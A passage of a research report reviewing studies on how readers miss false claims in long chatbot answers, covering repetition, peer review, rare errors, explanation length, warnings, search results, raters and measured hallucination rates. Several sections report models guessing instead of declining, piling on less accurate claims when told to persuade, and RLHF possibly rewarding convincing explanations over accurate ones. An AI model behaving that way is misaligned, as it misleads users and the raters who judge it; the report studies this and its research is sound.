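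Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing, they estimated that repetition raises a statement's perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If people's ratings on a six-point scale typically varied by 1.2 points, repetition would raise the average rating by a little under half a point. That is enough to tip some doubtful readers towards belief, but far too little to make people accept anything they hear twice. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with more repetition.

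Repetition made statements more believable when people judged them straight after first seeing them, and the effect was about as strong when the second version was a paraphrase. Long answers often state a point in the opening, explain it in the middle and repeat it in a summary. A model that gets a date wrong and then relies on it in the summary may make the error more believable. However, nearly all of this research used lists of separate statements, often ones whose truth people were unlikely to know.

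*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* lists experiments in which repetition raised belief in both plausible and implausible statements, and even in statements that contradicted what people knew. Ye and colleagues add that repetition doesn't reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements.

General warnings don't seem to help much either. The average effect was 0.34 in studies that warned people before the first reading that some statements might be false, and 0.44 in studies that didn't, a difference that was not reliable once Ye and colleagues allowed for other differences between the studies. This is roughly what truth-default theory would lead us to expect of a warning that nothing in the text sustains. What people did while reading made a larger difference:

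| First encounter with the statements | Average effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| Read or heard them passively | 0.47 |
| Did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| Judged whether each one was true | 0.10 |
| Received a sign that the statement was false | −0.18 |

The benefit of judging each statement appears to fade after about two days. Telling people specifically that a claim was false even reversed the usual effect of repetition, so that they rated the repeated claim as less true than a new one. Someone reading a long answer would probably benefit more from asking whether each claim is true than from a notice at the bottom of the screen saying that the chatbot makes mistakes, though this would take much longer.

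Ye and colleagues also looked at the share of true statements in each study and found no sign that it changed the effect of repetition. This is one of the few results that involve the amount of true material around a false claim, but it is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Their estimate for moving from all false to all true statements ranges from a decrease of 0.39 to an increase of 0.35, and either would be about as large as the average effect of repetition. The analysis also compared different studies instead of assigning readers to different mixtures of true and false statements, and it measured how much repetition adds to belief, which is weak evidence of how many errors a reader would find.

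### Experts looking for errors

Journals ask peer reviewers to find the faults in a paper before deciding whether to publish it, whereas the readers described so far had little reason to search for mistakes. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, studied 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers, and sent all three to every reviewer over the course of the study.

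Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a detection rate of 29% to 33%. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) gives a lower rate for minor errors, with reviewers reporting between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five, or 17% to 22%. A wrong date in an otherwise sound answer is probably more like the minor errors.

The counts may understate what reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from another *BMJ* test of this kind described listing three fatal flaws, saying that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. In the journal's statistics, this reviewer would appear to have missed most of the errors. Houghton also notes that some reviewers in the larger trial recommended rejection before identifying every error,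 and that some may not have been familiar with randomised trials.

Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, however. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no obvious reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified the most commonly caught error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with less than 40% of the others.

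Several reviewers catch more errors than one, but they can still miss many. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of catching an error, two would both miss it 49% of the time, and three would all miss it 34% of the time. Real groups of reviewers probably do worse, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

Training helped peer reviewers find slightly more errors in the short term. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, reported that reviewers in the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 in the untrained group. Six months after the training, the benefit was no longer apparent. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which reviewed evidence up to April 2022, found only one trial that measured error detection. In that trial of 418 reviewers, trained reviewers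 found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane's reviewers had low confidence in this result.

To catch a planted error of method, a reviewer has to judge whether a study's design was sound. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) instead used errors that anyone could in principle confirm from the page. The errors came from a published report of a stem-cell treatment for heart failure, which contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not all be true. One table gave 18.1% of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the total. Another gave a change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7. These errors had passed through peer review into print, as fabricated references sometimes do, and were not planted for an experiment.

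Cole and colleagues asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. Half were medical students, and the rest included junior doctors, consultants and professors. Those who recorded their time typically spent about 20 minutes. Together they found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the participants found none. Even readers who had published research and spent at least the typical time found only 11.5%.

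Detection rates varied widely between errors. Even the most obvious discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers, and none of the 260 readers noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure class of −24.8, on a scale that has no negative values. If every discrepancy had the average chance of detection, about fifteen independent readers would have an even chance of catching any particular one. But adding readers may do very little to catch the hardest errors.

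Some readers did not really follow the instructions. When Cole and colleagues asked them afterwards what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both main tables. Many had been comparing the two groups of patients or looking for conclusions, as people normally do with a trial report. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer to learn about penicillin is in much the same position, except that nobody has asked them to look for errors.

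These experiments are the best evidence in this report that competent people miss errors in long documents even when looking for them, but they are weaker evidence about why. Neither team varied the number of true statements around an error, so we can't tell whether the sound parts of the papers made the faults harder to see or whether reviewers would have done just as badly with the faulty passages alone. A paper with fourteen planted errors or 39 discrepancies is also unusually bad, while an answer with a single false claim has no other errors to make the reader suspicious.

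### When errors are rare

People looking for something tend to miss it more often when it rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in the laboratory by asking people to search pictures for a target and varying how many of the pictures contained one. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives their results:

| Pictures containing a target | Targets missed |
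|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport baggage screeners and drivers watching for hazards. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added extra breast scans to the normal work of a radiology practice, where about 1% of cases then involved cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancers were common.

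*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes two changes that occur when targets become rare. People become more reluctant to report a target, so they miss more real ones but raise fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer objects before giving up. In text, a reader who had only become more reluctant might doubt "1944" but let it pass, and a small push could be enough to make them check. If the reader had stopped looking, they would have no such doubt to prompt a check.

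All of this evidence comes from searching images or scenes, so it doesn't establish that the same thing happens with false claims in text. There is reason to expect that it would, because a page stays in view until the reader decides to move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this point about radiologists' scans, contrasting them with the brief signals in older research on vigilance. But a screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, while a reader can't tell a false date from a true one by its appearance, so readers may be limited more by what they know than by how long they keep looking.

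It is also unclear what "rare" would mean to a reader. A low error rate per claim can still leave an error in most long answers, so whether errors seem rare may depend on whether the reader thinks about individual claims or whole answers. A reader who seldom notices the errors will come to think of them as rare either way.

If the effect holds for text, the experiments on the Moses illusion and on peer review overestimate how well readers would detect errors in a chatbot's answers, because half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were distorted and the *BMJ* papers contained many errors. The peer-review experiments could also underestimate detection, because a reviewer who has found three fatal flaws may stop looking. An experiment could separate these two biases by planting the same error in two copies of a paper, alone in one and with thirteen others in the other, and comparing how often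 reviewers report it.

The low-prevalence effect has been hard to reduce even in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was adding occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. Chatbot users seldom get that kind of practice, since nobody tells them which claims were wrong.

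## Experiments on errors in machine-written answers

Some of the errors in these experiments are a model's own mistakes, and the researchers planted the others. Most participants know they are supposed to judge accuracy, which probably makes them more alert than people using a chatbot at home or at work.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to read a model's answers to 40 questions each and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Some judged GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, and others judged a version of GPT-4o on trivia. The researchers included many questions on which the models' internal confidence was low, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

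In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Participants scored about 0.6, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' internal information about reliability.

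Steyvers and colleagues suggest two ways this gap could arise without the models hiding their doubts, though they tested neither. People tend to prefer detailed explanations, so RLHF may reward a model for writing convincing ones. Or, after giving an answer, a model may continue with whatever text best fits it, which would make the explanation sound assured whether or not the answer is right. The first cause corresponds to selection and the second to by-product.

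The second experiment tested length directly. The researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the stated confidence, in about nine words. Each question appeared in all nine versions, spread across participants, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the results.

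People were more confident in an answer with a long explanation than in one with a short explanation, and least confident in a bare answer. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect on confidence as if they didn't. But the extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the data favoured no real difference.

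Longer explanations thus raised confidence in both right and wrong answers. A reader who rejects any answer that seems probably wrong would reject fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, when the explanations were long.

Both AUC scores may be low partly because of the experiment's design. Steyvers and colleagues assigned the phrases "I am sure" and "I am not sure" without regard to the model's internal confidence, so the phrases often misled people. When they analysed only the cases in which the two matched, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right less often than the model (33% against 39%).

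The experiment's main limitation as evidence about embedded false claims is that the extra words explained the answer. When an answer is wrong, its explanation gives reasons to believe it, and some of those reasons are likely to be false too. The experiment therefore shows that more supporting text makes a claim more believable, but it does not show that unrelated true claims have the same effect.

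Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, came closer to testing a false claim among true ones. They paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to say whether each of 15 answers was correct. GPT-5 had written the answers to critical-thinking problems, such as whether an argument about free speech depended on an unstated assumption. In seven of the answers, the reasoning was sound but the researchers had made the final conclusion wrong. The table gives the rates that the researchers estimated with a statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals for wrong answers.

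| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 29% | −4 points |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 19% | 35 points |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 21% | 10 points |

Participants did worse than chance on the short and long answers, rejecting fewer than half of the wrong ones. With short answers, they rejected right conclusions slightly more often than wrong ones. They could in principle have caught every error without outside knowledge, because each wrong conclusion contradicted the reasoning before it. Some did notice, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

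The apparent advantage of medium-length answers is much less certain. Their interval overlaps with both of the others, though overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. If we treat the estimates as independent, the difference between medium and short answers would be statistically significant by the usual test, while the difference between medium and long answers would narrowly miss significance.

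A bigger problem is that each question had an answer of only one length. Friedman and colleagues sorted the answers into thirds by word count after they were written, so each group had just over two wrong answers on average. If the medium-length group happened to contain the most obvious contradictions, the results would look the same. The statistical model allowed some questions to be harder than others, but it can't reliably separate difficulty from length with so few questions.

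The longest answer had 150 words, about one and a half times as many as the penicillin answer, and the median was 70. An answer of 70 words would count as long in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Neither provides much evidence about chatbot answers that fill several screens.

### Small errors and large ones

People are much better at noticing an outlandish error than a modest one. For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: one true, one with a minor error and one with a major error. For a question about the sun's colour seen from space, the true answer said white, the one with a minor error said pale violet, and the one with a major error said neon green and added that space agencies closely guard this secret. Each of the 419 participants rated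 the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 to 5.

Participants correctly judged 72% of the true answers, 53% of those with major errors and 29% of those with minor errors. The size of the error may not explain all of this difference, because mentioning a closely guarded secret could arouse suspicion whatever colour the answer gave. The planted error was also often the direct answer to the question, which readers are likely to check most carefully. They might miss more errors in details further down the answer, given the earlier finding that people overlook errors in the background of a sentence.

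Half the participants saw a warning with each answer, saying that responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The warning raised detection of minor errors from 25% to 32% and of major errors from 48% to 57%, but did not reliably change how people rated the true answers. This is a better result than Levine reports for general suspicion.

Two features of the experiment may have helped the warning work. It appeared beside every answer, so people were less likely to forget it. Two-thirds of the answers were also false, so people who took the warning seriously soon found errors that gave them reason to keep doing so. With a chatbot that gets one claim in forty wrong, readers would find such confirmation much less often. Even in this favourable setting, people who saw the warning missed about two-thirds of the minor errors.

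Nahar and colleagues also let participants like, dislike or share each answer. People liked 71% of the true answers, 52% of those with minor errors and 34% of those with major errors. Compared with true answers, the rate was 19 percentage points lower for minor errors and 37 points lower for major ones, so training a model on these likes would push about twice as hard against major errors as against minor ones. The mild version of selection requires this pattern, although the experiment involved no training. The warning made people dislike false answers more often but had no reliable effect on likes.

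In a second experiment, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether search results would help. They used answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, and randomly assigned 560 participants to one of three groups. One group saw only the answers. Another saw three Google results alongside each answer. Participants in the remaining group had to run a search themselves, starting from a query that the researchers had already typed in. These are the average accuracy ratings from both experiments:

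| Experiment and condition | True answer | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| 2024, warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| 2025, answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| 2025, search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| 2025, own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more doubtful of false answers, about as much when the results were supplied as when people searched for themselves. Only people who searched for themselves became more confident in the true answers. The supplied results were as relevant and as often correct as those people found themselves, so their quality doesn't explain this difference. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when a system supplies it in support of its own answer.

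The ratings for minor errors are the most worrying. People gave answers with minor errors an average of about 3.4, on the accurate side of the scale, even though the search results contained a correct answer in about nine cases out of ten. Many people had the correction in front of them and either didn't notice it or didn't think it mattered.

Searching would probably help less outside the experiment, because the researchers required a search for every answer and supplied a query aimed at the right question. Someone reading an answer with forty claims has to decide which to look up, and has no particular reason to choose the false one if it doesn't seem suspicious.

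Developers also have a reason to hesitate before offering this kind of help. Although it helped participants notice errors, it lowered their opinion of the model. Those who saw search results rated its overall quality at about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 among those who saw only the answers.

### Explanations that argue for an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what happens when people can't easily check an answer. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

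The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer and a different text: the model's reasoning trace, which is the working it writes before answering; a summary of that trace; an explanation, written afterwards, of why the answer was right; or an explanation that argued both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
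|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Explanation in favour | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Explanation for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and explanations in favour are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures don't really support this. Both made people accept more right answers, but acceptance of wrong answers stayed the same with traces and rose by only four points with explanations in favour. Judging by the difference between the two acceptance rates, people who read a trace were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who read arguments on both sides.

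Traces seem to have made people accept more right answers, and arguments on both sides seem to have also made them reject more wrong ones. Rejecting wrong answers may matter more to someone deciding whether to act on medical or legal advice. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of ten points could easily be chance. Only the rise in accepted right answers is large enough to take seriously, and it is barely large enough.

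Research by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, supports the broader conclusion more directly. On general knowledge questions, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on incorrect ones. If a model becomes more coherent without becoming more accurate, its errors could therefore be harder to notice.

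Participants in the exam experiment also said whether each text helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of the reasoning traces and 83% of the explanations in favour, even though a different model had written those explanations afterwards. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. Helpful traces may have persuaded participants, or participants may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

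### Persuading with many facts

The number of factual claims in a conversation is a strong predictor of how much a chatbot changes people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 adults in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots running on 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

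The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to supply facts, and fewer than ten under the other instructions.

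Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anywhere from quite weak to almost perfect.

A later experiment gives stronger evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that constraining the AI cut its average number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasion between conditions. The pattern also held among the human persuaders alone, so it isn't specific to AI. But a conversation with three times as many claims is probably also longer, and length may explain some of the difference in persuasion.

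Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. However, Scientific American reports that in related experiments on elections, the models made mostly accurate claims, although those arguing for right-leaning candidates made many more inaccurate ones.

The fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the false claims helped persuade people. Asking the chatbot for more facts gives it more material to persuade with, but may also exhaust the well-established facts on an issue, leaving the model to produce doubtful ones. In that case, true claims could account for all the additional persuasion. A direct test would show people two versions of the same argument, one with its false claims intact and one with true claims of similar force in their place. If both versions shifted opinions equally, the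 false claims would have added no persuasion beyond what the true ones provided.

Of the reader experiments, these conversations come closest to strategic use of false claims, because the researchers gave the models a goal that a reader's false belief could help them reach. But the fall in accuracy isn't evidence that a model represented particular claims as false and used them anyway. A change in someone's opinion on public sector pay also doesn't show whether that person noticed an error.

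### When readers miss a correction

Readers can also miss a true statement that contradicts what they believe. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes an experiment in which the user made the false claim and the model's reply corrected it. The researchers first collected replies from seven models to requests for study material or academic papers about a false statement. The models objected to the statement in 65% of their replies, though often indirectly, such as by calling it an oversimplification. About 29% of all the replies mixed objections with praise or agreement. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and the objection usually took up two or three of them.

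Next, the researchers showed a selection of these replies to 300 speakers of English, German and Chinese. Participants rated how accurate a statement was, read a reply, listed three search terms they would take from it, and then rated the statement again. Because the researchers presented the task as a test of the model's suggestions, participants were reading for information, as people usually do with a chatbot, rather than to find errors.

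| Kind of reply | English speakers' ratings that called the statement inaccurate | German speakers' ratings that called the statement inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objection | 29% | 29% |
| Explicit statement that the claim was false | 47% | 44% |

Even when the reply plainly said the statement was false, more than half the ratings did not reflect the correction. Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably lowered belief in the false statements. Among Chinese speakers, the only replies that reliably changed ratings were those that first agreed with the statement and then objected indirectly. The Chinese group was also more educated, so language may not explain the difference.

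The experiment doesn't establish the title's suggestion that long replies bury their corrections. It had no condition in which people read only the correction, and the statements came from difficult academic tests, so some people may have read the correction without understanding it. Because all the statements were false, the results also can't show how often people would doubt a true one.

The experiment still helps interpret other studies, because it measured what people believed after reading. If people often fail to take in a correction, they probably also fail to take in some of the errors, and those errors do little harm. An experiment that only counts the errors people mark can't distinguish a reader who believed a false date from one who skimmed past it without taking it in. Fazio's experiments with stories avoided this problem by testing people afterwards, and researchers could do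 the same with chatbot answers.

### Paid raters

Experiments on detecting errors, and much of the training of models, depend on paid online workers to judge text. Their judgments can be very unreliable. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowd workers compared hotel descriptions with short summaries a language model had written from them. The workers had to mark every passage that was incorrect, misleading or impossible to verify from the description.

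Each worker also got two summaries with obvious errors, to check that they were paying attention. One described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, despite the promise of a bonus that would raise their pay by more than half. The language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed.

Many workers marked text that was correct. Experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no real error in 32. The problem was worse with longer hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description assumed it wasn't there, although the instructions encouraged them to use the search function.

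Workers also disagreed about where the errors were. When two workers judged the same summary, only about a third of the passages one marked overlapped with any the other marked. The difficulty of the task must partly explain this. In an earlier exercise, people only had to say whether a summary contained an error and of what kind, and about two-thirds of the judgments remained after a single attention check.

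These results make any detection rate from crowd workers harder to interpret. People who mark a lot of text will catch more errors by luck, and people who aren't paying attention will miss errors that an interested reader would have caught. Nahar and colleagues excluded participants who failed their attention checks, which removes some careless people but also makes those who remain less typical of ordinary readers.

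Over-marking also affects what a model could learn from ratings. If about half the marks are mistaken, training on them would penalise true claims about as often as false ones. A model might then earn good ratings most reliably by writing claims that a hurried worker can quickly find in the source. Training would therefore improve accuracy mainly on claims that are easy to check. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues have studied what models learn from raters with limited time.

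More conscientious raters may have similar trouble. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators assess answers from several models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so density may not have been the cause.

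### Separating length, polish and true claims

None of these experiments varied the number of true claims around a fixed false one while keeping everything else the same. Steyvers and colleagues made answers longer by adding reasons to believe them. In the political conversations, a chatbot that made more claims probably also wrote more words, and its arguments may have been better organised. Nobody rewrote the same answer in clumsier prose to test whether the quality of the prose mattered by itself.

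The right remedy depends on why readers miss errors. If they run out of time or attention, shorter answers should help, whether or not the deleted text was true. If a series of accurate facts leads them to trust the next claim, cutting empty phrases wouldn't help, and they might need a reminder that one correct date doesn't guarantee that another is correct. If polished writing makes them less likely to notice errors, a developer could make the writing plainer without removing any information.

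To help separate the first two causes, researchers could surround one of Nahar and colleagues' minor errors with 300 words of true facts for some readers and 300 words of filler for others. The filler would make no checkable claims, only general remarks and restatements of the question. If readers of the true facts are worse than the other readers at telling the error from a true version of the claim, the facts themselves are making it harder to catch.

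Such an experiment would need far more people than most of those above. If each reader judged one answer, researchers would need about 290 readers per group to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 30% to 20%. Friedman and colleagues had an average of 56 judgments of wrong answers at each length, all from the same 24 people.

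## Measurements of where false claims fall in model answers

The experiments on readers mostly used errors that researchers had planted or selected. How often people encounter such errors in ordinary use, and where in an answer they appear, depends on what models write when no one has altered the text.

### How many answers contain an error

Aigazine reports both kinds of error rate for three OpenAI models. OpenAI ran the models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and used a grading model with web access to check the answers for mistakes.

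| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Fewer than one in a hundred of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong, but about one answer in seventeen contained a major error. If errors fell independently, these figures would imply that answers contained only about seven claims. Many chatbot answers are longer than that, so errors may cluster in the same answers. If the answers averaged twenty claims, for example, each flawed answer would contain nearly three errors. Alternatively, the second column may exclude minor errors that the first includes. A wrong year for a Nobel Prize, for instance, might not count as major. The share of answers with any error would then be higher than 5.8%.

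Figures for newer models are harder to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed them back. The rate could mean the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers that contain an error. If 4.2% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, 82% of forty-claim answers would contain at least one. If 4.2% of forty-claim answers contained an error, only about 0.1% of claims would be wrong. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, didn't give the number of test items.

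OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a response-level error rate for prompts from conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, though OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts should be much higher than in ordinary use.

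The prompt set includes a conversation only if a user noticed something wrong, so it probably favours subjects on which people catch mistakes. A model could therefore improve a great deal on this test while still making embedded errors that nobody flags.

Reducing the error rate of individual claims also reduces the share of answers with an error, but by a smaller proportion. According to a Substack post by karozieminski, OpenAI says single factual claims from GPT-5.5 are right about 23% more often than those from GPT-5.4. That is impossible if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already right, so the figure may mean 23% fewer wrong claims. Cutting a claim-level error rate of 2% by 23% would lower the share of forty-claim answers with an error from 55% to 46%, a fall of only a sixth.

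### Guessing at unknown facts

Leading models differ widely in how they handle questions they can't answer correctly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from 42 economically relevant fields. The firm takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

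Artificial Analysis reported this rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. karozieminski reports that the older GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and guessed 86% of the time when it didn't know. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions (0.86 × 43%).

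The test provides little evidence about where false claims fall, because a short answer has no surrounding claims. When the model lacks a fact the test asks for, it can only guess or decline to answer. In a long answer, it can leave out a missing date without anyone noticing. A high guessing rate still gives reason to expect that the model will guess when a long answer does call for a date it lacks.

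### Summaries that get worse towards the end

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, measured position directly. They had four models summarise documents and asked for long summaries of between 200 and 2,000 words, depending on the length of the source. A language model then split every sentence of each summary into claims. Another program, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, compared each claim with every sentence in the source and kept the best match:

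> score of a claim = highest support from any single sentence in the source

Finally, the researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores within each part. The table shows the results for two of the models on Wikipedia articles, averaged here over eight source lengths and expressed out of 100.

| Model | First fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
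|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 67.1 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.5 | 82.4 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 82.1 |

Llama's summaries became steadily less faithful to the source as they went on, with the largest drop at the end. Those by Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini followed the same pattern, but Mistral's were least faithful at the beginning. Llama's summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports also became less faithful towards the end. All four models are small and date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

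Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news stories to test whether summaries naturally get looser towards the end because writers put the main points first. The scores dipped around the middle and then recovered, while those for Llama's summaries of similar material kept falling, so the decline is not inevitable in summaries.

The scoring method could still exaggerate the effect. A summary might end with "Penicillin took thirteen years and two teams to reach a patient". The source could contain every part of that claim, but in different sentences, so the claim would get a low score. Summaries of news stories may contain fewer such conclusions, which would make the comparison with human writers less reassuring.

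A score of 62 doesn't mean that 38% of the claims were false. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 check Llama's long summaries sentence by sentence, it rated them between 79% and 87% faithful overall. They didn't break those ratings down by position, which would have helped show whether the decline depends on the scoring method.

### The same model answering from memory

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) also tested Llama 3.1 8B, but on a different task, and found no systematic rise in the share of false claims towards the end of answers. The model answered questions about obscure subjects without a source document, and a larger model checked each claim against evidence. The researchers grouped the answers by number of claims and plotted the share of false claims at each relative position. They cite three earlier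 papers that had reported increases.

Their plots cover only answers of up to twelve claims, because they had too few longer ones for statistically significant results. Even the short penicillin answer, with about sixteen claims, would fall outside that range. The researchers also removed about a fifth of the claims for being unclear out of context, such as "He rose to international fame." Writers tend to use pronouns after introducing someone by name, so this filter may have removed more claims from later positions. That would bias the trend only if the removed claims differed in accuracy from the rest.

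The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Yang and colleagues measure whether claims are supported by the source document, while Vazhentsev and colleagues measure whether they are true. If Llama ended a summary of an article about penicillin with a correct fact that the article doesn't mention, the first study would give that claim a low score and the second would count it as true. A model could therefore add more unsupported claims late in a summary without making more factual errors. Checking the late claims in Llama's summaries against outside evidence would show how many were false and how many were true but missing from the source.

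### Invented objects in descriptions of pictures

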